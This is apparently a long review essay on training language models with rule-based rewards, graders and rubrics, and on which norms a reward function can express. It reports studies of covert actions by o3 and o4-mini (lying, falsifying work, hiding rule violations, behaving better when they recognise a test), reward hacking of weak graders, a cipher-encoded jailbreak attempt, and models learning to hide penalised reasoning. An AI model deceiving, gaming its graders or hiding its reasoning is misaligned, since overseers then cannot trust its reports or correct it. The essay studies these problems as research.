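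Graders are also inconsistent. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, had a language model extract rules from examples of preferred answers, and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to check whether each output followed them. When they asked this grader the same question 100 times, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time on average. They consider this highly consistent, but the lowest possible figure is 50%, and a deterministic program would score 100%. Inconsistency matters for GRPO because if the grader accidentally marks down one of four equally good rollouts, training makes that rollout less likely. Averaging over many rules reduces this noise, and AutoRule did improve the model, whose length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo reached 21.6%, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline.

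### Deliberative alignment

In the methods described so far, only the grader works from the rules, and the model in training has to infer them from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1.

A reasoning model trained only to be helpful receives prompts together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety specification. It writes out reasoning that refers to the specification, and then an answer. A grader that also has the specification filters out poor examples. Developers then delete the specification from the prompts and train the model to imitate the remaining examples. Since the rules no longer appear in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them. Finally, developers train the model with reinforcement learning, using the grader to score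 its new answers against the specification. No step needs answers written or labelled by people.

In one example, a user encodes a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. The user wants an untraceable payment method for their own pornographic site, so the police cannot find them. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and notes that the user is trying to trick it. It then refuses the request.

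According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the grader reads the model's reasoning when it filters the examples, but during reinforcement learning it reads only the prompt and the final answer, because penalizing the reasoning could teach the model to hide it. The second stage therefore uses an outcome reward, which does not depend on whether o1 recalled the right clause.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, while refusing few harmless requests. But these models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much the method contributed. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the attacks were designed for models that don't reason about their rules. thezvi praises the method for teaching a fixed set of rules but objects to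 relying on it for more than that. A model judges outputs inside its own training loop, and people check the results only afterwards, so mistakes in the starting model or the written rules could become entrenched.

Later studies found that the method had large but incomplete effects. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used it to train small open models to imitate reasoning written by larger ones. Even when the models had learned to reason about safety, they still gave unsafe answers that resembled the original model's behavior. These failures were often inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to a prompt that had produced an unsafe one, more than half were safe in many cases.

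Pathmanathan and Huang used this inconsistency to choose safer answers. They compared the trained model's internal representation of each of the eight answers with the original model's, and kept the answer for which the two differed most. This cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, and by 22% to 48% in models also trained with reinforcement learning. The classifier Llama Guard 3 both supplied the training reward and judged the test answers, so the tests would miss any unsafe answers it overlooks. The results may also apply less well to o1, since OpenAI's method does not require a small model to imitate a larger one.

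*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, such as lying, falsifying work and hiding rule violations. Covert actions became much less common in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, but they did not disappear, and part of the improvement probably came from the models recognizing that they were being tested. The Decoder reports that further training aimed only at performance made deception more common again, and that the model referred to the specification less often.

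### Rubrics for individual prompts

Some requirements apply to only one prompt, unlike a general rule such as "don't be judgmental", which applies to thousands. A good answer about chest pain, for example, has to mention things that would be irrelevant in an answer about a rash. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own list of criteria, called a rubric. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

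In the explicit version of the reward, a grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program computes

r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the pitfall. The formula reduces to the ordinary verifiable reward when there is only one criterion and a program can check it.

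Like AgentLTL's compliance score, this average can be high despite a serious violation. For example, a hypothetical medical rubric could have four essential criteria, two important ones and one pitfall, "avoids recommending a dangerous dose", for a total weight of 6.3. An answer that meets every other criterion but recommends the dangerous dose would get a reward of 5.4/6.3 = 0.86, which is higher than the 5.3/6.3 = 0.84 for a safe answer that leaves out one essential fact.

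In the implicit version, the grader receives the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The grader could let a dangerous dose decide the rating, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria. This version did better overall.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, they trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

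| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points to the plain rating, and a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. A fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt did worse because it left out what each question required.

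GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the test answers in the main evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would do well in both. The multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond is more independent, and training with rubrics did about 7% better there, in relative terms, than training with a plain rating.

Rubrics can also supplement a program's checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

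### Training on moral dilemmas

Rubrics suit moral reasoning because a dilemma may have several defensible resolutions, so a single correct verdict is a poor target. For MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, experts wrote rubrics that list what a good answer should consider, such as the people affected and the trade-offs between them. One part of the benchmark contains everyday dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a given theory, such as utilitarianism.

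Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned these rubrics into a reward:

r = (share of positive weight the answer earns) − (share of negative weight it triggers)

The formula adds up desirable and undesirable features separately, so the undesirable ones matter even when there are few of them. If a rubric contains only one undesirable feature, an answer that triggers it loses a full point. In the medical example above, a separate penalty would lower the dangerous answer's score from 1 to 0, while the safe answer would keep its score of 4.4/5.4 = 0.81.

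The benchmark normally uses GPT-5 as its grader, which would be too expensive for training, so Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5's judgments. Its judgments matched GPT-5's 87.07% of the time on the everyday dilemmas but only 69.21% on the theories.

They wanted to know whether moral reasoning needs a different kind of training algorithm. GRPO and DAPO maximize the reward and may settle on one style of answer. FlowRL tries to produce answers in proportion to exp(βr), where β is a constant, so it should keep several good styles. The table shows the score of a single answer after training:

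| Algorithm | Qwen, everyday | Llama, everyday | Qwen, theories | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO did best in every column, so preserving variety gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that high-scoring answers to the dilemmas they examined were more alike in meaning than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. This similarity may be due more to the rubrics than to morality, because each dilemma has one list of considerations, and answers that mention all of them will resemble each other even if they reach different conclusions.

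The scores on the theories deserve particular caution. DAPO raised the Qwen model's score on them by 0.31, but the grader that supplied the reward disagreed with GPT-5 on nearly a third of its judgments.

### When the grader is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, examines how such errors affect training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

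A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92% of each. The panel can also be wrong, but it agreed with medical and science experts about as much as such experts usually agree with each other.

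The researchers checked the model every 25 training steps and picked out the criteria for which it had just begun to receive credit. They then measured how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

| Grader in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Some false credit is expected, because a grader that suddenly counts a criterion as met is more likely than average to have misread something. The increase under the weak grader is stronger evidence of reward hacking. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was false. The reward kept rising, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

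The results on HealthBench were similar. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended.

The 53,447 cases of false credit fell into three groups. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single questions, much as Mu and colleagues did with their propositions, may be an easy way to reduce the first kind of mistake.

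A panel of three leading models is too expensive for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no grader. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The measure is the average, per token, of

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)

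This measure is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write what the rubric asks for without being prompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the weak grader's own reward kept climbing almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the measure to decide when to stop training.

### When the rubric is wrong

A perfect grader would still reward bad answers if the rubric left something out. Suppose the rubric for the clinic's assistant requires its reply to the insurer to explain that the patient has not consented and to name the form the insurer needs. A grader that gives full credit to a reply that never names the form has made an error. But if the reply does both things and also mentions the patient's diagnosis, the grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give full marks, because no criterion forbids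 the disclosure.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two problems by having the same panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models, once with the rubric and once without it. They report the most detail for the medical model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. A misreading by the training grader cannot explain this reversal, since the panel judged the answers both times.

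After training, ratings given without the rubric on a seven-point scale rose by 1.07 points for completeness, but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for what they included. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require accuracy or the absence of something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and absence criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers trained only one model in each condition, but the same imbalance would be a serious problem for norms, because many norms are prohibitions, and it is easier to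 list what a reply to an insurer must contain than everything it must not reveal.

A stronger grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall quality rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one; in science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric as the model's behavior changes, but leave testing these changes to later work.

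## Which norms a reward function can express

Better rubrics and stronger graders would correct many of the mistakes in rule-based rewards, but some critics argue that no reward function, however carefully written, can express certain norms. The main arguments for this view come from legal philosophy, the mathematics of reinforcement learning and ethics.

### Vague terms

A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discusses this rule in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). More careful drafting reduces such doubts but cannot remove them, because rules for interpreting words are also made of words. Hart called this feature of language open texture.

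The argument's premises are that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and that they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Whoever banned vehicles chose quiet over cars but never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. When such a case arises, somebody has to make a new choice, which a program cannot do. It applies its programmer's definition, which settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", as Hart wrote of judges who freeze the meaning of a rule. The keyword list that penalized Sophia Morgan's assistant for writing "private" was a definition of this kind.

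Hart thought that most cases were clear and that some rules, such as the rule against killing, had few exceptions. But Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, insisted that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself, according to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). If Fuller was right, a checker handles the clear cases well only because nothing unusual has happened yet.

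In an economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a legal command whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when someone judges what they did. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide which ones those are. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

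In Kaplow's terms, a checker programmed before training is a rule, while a grader that has to decide whether a message discloses more than is reasonable applies a standard. The program costs less when there are many similar cases, since a run like DeepSeek's has to score millions of rollouts. The grader costs less when cases are varied and each new type would need its own code.

Graders and decided cases are therefore the natural reply to the argument from vagueness. Hart described a judge in a doubtful case as asking whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter. A grader can make that comparison using collections of court decisions, like those in PrivaCI-Bench. Legislatures also delegate by requiring "safe systems" of work and leaving an agency to specify what that means in each industry. A developer can similarly send disputed outputs to experts and add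 their decisions to the grader's instructions.

This reply succeeds in getting vague norms into a reward. In a borderline case, however, there are good reasons on both sides, so the grader's verdict is a choice, yet training treats it as the correct answer. Kaplow adds that a standard works almost like a rule once everyone knows how the adjudicator will decide. After thousands of graded rollouts, a model may predict its grader's verdicts that well. If so, the vague standard has become a precise rule that nobody wrote down or approved. A court has the authority to make law in this way, but a grader has it only if the people responsible for the norm review its decisions.

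### Disagreement, missing facts and change

Even a clear norm can be the wrong one to train on. A reward gives each output one score, but the people affected may disagree about what that score should be, so the model could learn only one group's view. The prompt may also omit the fact that decides the case. If the norm changes after training, the model could still follow the old one.

All three problems occur in practice. In Tamber and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators disagreed more than a fifth of the time about whether a message leaked information. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) note in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that ideas such as justice and dignity vary between communities, and they ask benchmark builders to state which values they chose.

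Supplying missing facts can improve models' privacy decisions. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) used models' explanations of their decisions to find out what each case left unclear, and then clarified it. Precision, the share of positive judgments that are correct, rose by up to 13.3%, and recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds, by up to 22.3%.

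A reward of 1 for the correct verdict, and nothing otherwise, teaches the model to guess when a case omits a fact it needs. Suppose the verdict depends on whether the patient consented, the case doesn't say, and 70% of patients in such cases did. Answering "permitted" earns 0.7 on average, answering "prohibited" earns 0.3, and asking about consent earns nothing. If asking earned 0.8, the model would do best to ask whenever it was less than 80% sure of the verdict.

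A norm is hard to change once training has built it into the model's parameters. Deliberative alignment, for example, teaches a model to recall OpenAI's safety specification without seeing it, so the model needs more training when the specification changes.

The best reply is to put the norm in the prompt instead of the reward. The reward then depends on whether the model correctly applied the written policy, and updating the norm means editing that policy. AgentLTL offers some support for this approach. Its prompts spelled out each procedure, and training improved the model's compliance even with procedures it had not been trained on.

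To teach a model to apply the norms in a document, the training data should include the same case under conflicting documents. One clinic's policy might allow staff to send records to insurers on request, and another's might require a signed form. If every clinic in the data required the form, the model could ignore the document and still earn full reward.

Putting the norm in the prompt handles changes in norms well but only partly handles disagreement about them, because somebody still has to choose the document. A model trained to apply any written policy will also apply a bad one. If a company's procedure conflicts with privacy law, the model needs a way to determine which takes precedence. Many of the customs that contextual integrity relies on have also never been written down.

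### Duties that arise after a violation

An assistant that has emailed a patient's record to the wrong address should tell the clinic at once. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when another duty has been broken. A reward function that gives zero to every rollout with a violation gives the assistant no incentive to report the mistake, since it earns zero whether it reports the mistake or hides it.

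*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) addresses such duties in a small simulated world. The agent is not a language model but a merchant that gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, adds rewards for norms to those the agent already receives. Each norm is a formula in temporal logic, and a simple automaton tracks which relevant events have happened.

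The original restraining bolt rewarded the agent for compliance, which works badly for conditional norms. A merchant obeys the norm "if you are at a tree, do not take wood" at every step when it is not at a tree, so it can collect the reward indefinitely by wasting time.

Neufeld and colleagues worked through an example. The merchant earns 50 points for gathering an item and 100 for selling it, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Taking the wood is worth 50 points at once plus a sale six steps later:

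50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14

The bonus for each compliant step must exceed 103.14, or the merchant will take the wood. But the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits and collect the bonus while it fails to escape 15 times. Finishing the journey is worth more than that only if the bonus is below 59.99, so no bonus meets both conditions.

Neufeld and colleagues replaced the bonus with a penalty for each violation. Waiting then earns nothing, and in this example any penalty above 103.14 protects the tree. The merchant can still earn income from trade, unlike Li and Shi's proof-writing model, which stopped trying when it received only penalties.

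Separate penalties also give an agent that has broken one norm a reason to follow the norm that then applies. In one experiment, a merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 if bandits attacked it there and it did not hand over its goods. The trained merchant surrendered its goods in a dangerous area that it had to cross, then avoided a second one that it could go around. The automaton had to reset after each violation, because otherwise a merchant that had broken the rule once would have had no reason to follow it later.

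The same method worked for a norm with an exception and a norm with a deadline. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, so it learned to take wood once. A 50-point penalty for not reaching the market before sunset led it to choose a shorter, less profitable route.

These results show that a reward can express duties of repair, at least in a small world that the program can fully observe. Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error, which would be harder with hundreds of norms. The method also requires the checker to detect the first violation without the agent's help. If the assistant's report is the checker's only evidence of the misdirected email, reporting the mistake lowers the reward.

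### What step-by-step rewards can express

Restraining bolts need an automaton because the standard theory of reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that Markov rewards can't express some tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. If the agent's state is just its position, the reward can't depend on which way it moved before.

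A similar argument applies to equal treatment. Suppose two customers make identical refund requests, and the norm is to grant both or refuse both. Let g₁ and g₂ be the rewards for granting each request, and d₁ and d₂ the rewards for refusing. If both consistent outcomes are to earn the maximum, M, then

g₁ + g₂ = d₁ + d₂ = M

The inconsistent outcomes have rewards g₁ + d₂ and d₁ + g₂, which add up to 2M. Neither reward can exceed M, so both must equal M. Treating the customers differently therefore gets the same reward as treating them alike.

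Abel and colleagues sampled sets of acceptable behaviors in small random environments. Nearly every type of environment they tried had some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, in tasks with several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of behaviors only if the ranking comes from adding up the objectives with fixed weights. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes both "put safety first, and compare helpfulness only between equally safe behaviors" and "be as helpful as possible while keeping safety above a threshold".

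Their other example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Like a norm that an agent's changes must be reversible, it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a known environment, a developer can list every state from which return is possible and write the reward accordingly, but no single reward works in all environments.

These theorems require the reward to rank all behaviors correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some Markov reward can always make a particular behavior the best, provided that behavior always takes the same action in a given state. They defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training seldom finds the best behavior, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones. This is a good reason when training language models, since GRPO learns entirely from comparisons between imperfect rollouts.

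### Scoring a whole rollout

Language models mostly avoid the restriction that a reward cannot depend on earlier events. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states. A program can instead read a complete trace and check whether two customers got the same answer, or whether someone reported a misdirected email after it was sent. The model can also act on earlier events, because they are in the text it has read.

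Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, show why history matters with an example in which 80,000 vaccine doses are divided between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Under both plans, each country ends up with 40,000 doses, so a reward based on the final totals is the same, even though country B waits two months under the first plan. A reward based on the trace can compare the two countries' totals every month.

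The agent needs to remember those totals as well. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* shows that the fair choice in the same situation can reverse depending on what each party has already received. (*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves this by adding the running totals to the agent's state, after which ordinary reinforcement learning works again.)

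Scoring each rollout as a whole does not help with norms that apply across many rollouts. A support agent usually deals with one customer per conversation, so if it grants discretionary late refunds more often to customers with certain names, each conversation may look acceptable by itself. Comparing rollouts within a GRPO group does not reveal the pattern, because they all answer the same prompt. A developer could compare responses to prompts that differ only in the customer's name and reduce the reward whenever the decisions differ. This would catch only the kinds of unequal treatment that someone thought to test for.

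Some norms concern how often an agent does something. Suppose an agent has one ticket to give away and two people have equal claims to it, so the fair method is to toss a coin. If the agent gives the ticket to the first person with probability p, and the two possible outcomes earn R₁ and R₂, its average reward is

p R₁ + (1 − p) R₂

When R₁ and R₂ differ, the agent does best by always choosing the same person. When they are equal, every value of p earns the same reward, so always favoring the first person is as good as tossing a coin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that random choices can achieve fair results that no deterministic behavior can. In practice, a program can reward a random choice if the agent makes it by calling a random-number tool, because the trace then records the draw.

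Reward functions also cannot express some thresholds. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They proved that scores for individual trajectories cannot express the goal of making an event happen with at least a certain probability when exceeding that probability is no better. For instance, a company might want its agent to audit at least 5% of transactions. The agent would score highest by auditing everything if audits raise the score, or nothing if they lower it. Subramani and colleagues also note that no single number can represent some strict orders of priority, even if it is assigned to the agent's behavior as a whole.

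### Prohibitions and prices

Strict priority matters most for prohibitions. A reward puts success and violations on the same scale, so enough success can outweigh a violation. Critics conclude that a reward can only penalize breaking a norm, whereas a prohibition is supposed to rule the act out.

Yu scores software agents by u − λv, where u is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and v is the number of forbidden calls. A success with one forbidden call scores 1 − λ and a failure with none scores 0, so the violation scores higher whenever λ is below 1.

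Setting λ above 1 seems to solve the problem, because success is never worth more than 1. It does solve it for comparisons between individual rollouts. But training raises the average reward, and an agent may be choosing between ways of working that carry different risks. A cautious approach might complete 60% of tasks without violations, and a bolder one might complete 90% but make a forbidden call in one run out of ten. With λ = 2, the averages are

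- cautious: 0.6
- bold: 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7

The bold approach scores higher unless λ exceeds 3. If it made a forbidden call in only one run out of a hundred, λ would have to exceed 30. For any λ, some risk of a forbidden call is small enough to be worth taking, so fixed weights cannot express strict priority, as Skalse and Abate found.

Very large penalties can teach an agent to stop acting, and GRPO cancels out their size whenever a group contains only two different scores.

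Some norms suit a penalty that an agent can weigh against its other goals. Kaplow explains that penalties matched to the harm of each pollutant deter the worst pollution without stopping less harmful activities. Hart similarly says that reasonable care requires precautions only if they do not sacrifice too much else. Stopping to look before crossing a road sacrifices very little, unless the car is taking a man who is bleeding to death to the hospital. An agent can sensibly weigh risks in this way when deciding how thoroughly to check an address. Such a penalty does not suit a ban on paying strangers, because the company does not want its agent to make these payments even when they would complete the task.

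Developers have three alternatives for norms of this second kind. They can set a hard constraint, so that training maximizes success while keeping the violation rate below a limit. They can rank the objectives, so that success matters only when comparing behaviors with equally few violations. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for both. Developers can also block the act with a gate.

A constraint needs a limit, and testing cannot confirm a limit of zero. Even 300 runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 1%. Ranked objectives can make an agent nearly useless, because even a tiny reduction in violations outweighs any amount of help, so developers have to treat small differences as ties. A gate stops only the acts its checker recognizes in advance, and it teaches the model nothing. For a few precise and serious prohibitions, though,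 a gate is the only one of the three that prevents the act regardless of what the model has learned. For other norms, a penalty in the reward is reasonable, as long as someone has worked out what behavior it still allows.

### Complying for the right reasons

The last argument is that a model trained on rewards may act in line with a norm without following it, because following a norm means treating it as a reason to act. Reward training favors whatever conduct scores well, so a model might protect a patient's record only because doing so has earned points. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds that rewards naturally suit consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions purely by their consequences.

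Dargasz built an agent that works out its duties from reasons. It has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world where people stand on the bridge or fall into the water. Under the agent's rules, a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. When rules conflict, the agent follows the one with higher priority. If the agent ignores someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds the missing rule. A shield blocks moves that would violate the agent's duties, while a network trained by reinforcement learning carries out rescues.

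This design lets anyone read the rules behind the agent's decision. But the rules come from the judge's feedback, and in the prototype the judge is itself a rule-based program, so the design doesn't settle who decides the norm. Readable reasons can also be bad. Dargasz suggests that an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to save another is arguably reasoning soundly, but many people would call the push a serious violation.

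Ghasemi and Crowley draw on virtue ethics. They describe a virtue as a stable habit that persists when incentives, partners or context change, so an agent that is honest only while honesty is rewarded does not have the virtue of honesty. They propose testing agents by reversing their incentives or replacing the agents they work with. For training, they suggest a penalty, similar in form to the KL penalty, for departing from a template of virtuous behavior, and a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints. Their paper is a research plan without experiments, and it leaves open whether all this guidance would still end up as a single reward.

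The best reply is that a reward explains how a model acquired its behavior, which is separate from why it acts that way now. Children learn honesty partly through praise and punishment, and many become honest adults. Most laws also require only the right conduct, so a driver who stops at a red light for fear of a fine has obeyed the law. A refund procedure likewise requires only that the agent keep following it.

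Motives still matter because they affect what an agent does in situations that training did not cover. Two models can earn identical rewards during training and behave differently once violations go unpunished. Developers cannot tell such models apart by their rewards, so they have to test the models with different incentives, as Ghasemi and Crowley propose.

### Kinds of norm and kinds of check

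The practical question for a developer is how much a score for a single rollout can establish, and what has to supplement it:

| Kind of norm | Program | Grader | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise ban on an act | Yes | Rarely needed | A gate, if even one violation is too many |
| Order or deadline | Yes, from the trace | Less reliable | A complete record of events |
| Repair after a violation | Yes, with a separate penalty | Yes | A way to detect the violation without the agent's report |
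| Permission | Only if the conditions are precise | Yes | Credit for justified use |
| Vague standard | Clear cases only | Yes, but borderline verdicts are choices | Decided cases and human review |
| Norm that varies or changes | If someone updates the code | If it reads the current document | Training on conflicting documents |
| Keeping changes reversible | In a known environment | In part | Knowledge of what the agent could still undo |
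| Equal treatment of different users | Only within one rollout | Only within one rollout | Joint scoring of matched cases |
| Required frequency | Only if the trace records a random draw | Only if the trace records a random draw | Statistics from many runs |
| Strict priority over success | For known violations, not for risks | For known violations, not for risks | A constraint or ranked objectives |
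| Acting for the right reason | No | Stated reasons only | Tests with changed incentives |

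## Rewarding the reasons, and the risk of penalizing visible reasoning

A reward for the correct verdict also reinforces bad arguments that happen to reach it. Rewarding good reasons seems the natural remedy, but the effect depends on which text the reward scores, because a model gives reasons in more than one place.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has declined to send a patient's record to an insurer. Before replying, it wrote private reasoning, which its developer can read but the insurer never sees. It may have divided this reasoning with tags that label each passage as a kind of step, such as "check consent". In its reply, it explained that the patient has not signed the form.

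| What the reward scores | What a high score can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | The text contains the labelled step | Whether the step affected anything |
| Reasons cited in the explanation | The cited facts justify the decision under the norm | Whether the model decided for those reasons |
| Private reasoning | The text meets the grader's criteria | Whether the text still reflects how the model decides |

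Tags, like those checked by DeepSeek's format reward, are the easiest to check but reveal the least about the model's reasoning. *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made them more informative by connecting them to actions. The model labels its steps as planning, exploration or reflection, and a program rewards the labelled steps whose actions help to solve the task. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest unfamiliar tasks and took fewer redundant actions. For the clinic, a "check consent" tag should earn credit only if the trace shows that the assistant opened the consent form. Otherwise the assistant can earn the reward just by writing the tag.

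### Scoring cited reasons exactly

To score an explanation, a program has to determine which facts settled the decision. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show that this is possible for access rules, which allow or block an agent's tool calls. Each case consists of ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role, the data's destination and whether the message contains passwords. Each fact has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible cases, and a program can apply the rules to all of them.

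The program tests whether a set of facts settles a decision by holding those facts fixed and varying all the others. If the decision never changes, the set is sufficient. A sufficient set is minimal if leaving out any one of its facts would allow the decision to change. Ten facts form only 1,024 sets, so the program can list every minimal sufficient set for every case.

Here is an invented example. One rule blocks calls that send passwords to a public website, and another blocks calls by users who have not logged in and have broken rules before. A call breaks both rules. It has two minimal sufficient sets, {passwords, public website} and {not logged in, earlier violations}, and either is a complete reason for blocking it. The study scores an explanation with two quantities:

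precision = (cited facts that belong to any minimal set) / (all cited facts)

recall = (cited facts in the minimal set that the explanation covers best) / (all facts in that set)

The exact reward is the F1 score (the harmonic mean) of the two, with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. The table scores four explanations of the blocked call under this reward, under a check of the decision alone, and under a sufficiency check based on how far the cited facts settle the decision.

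| Facts cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Decision check | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, public website | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passwords, user's role | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | below 1 |
| User's role, tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | below 1 |
| All ten facts | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |

The last row matters most. An explanation that cites everything must include the real reason, so it gets full marks on the sufficiency check, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what to change.

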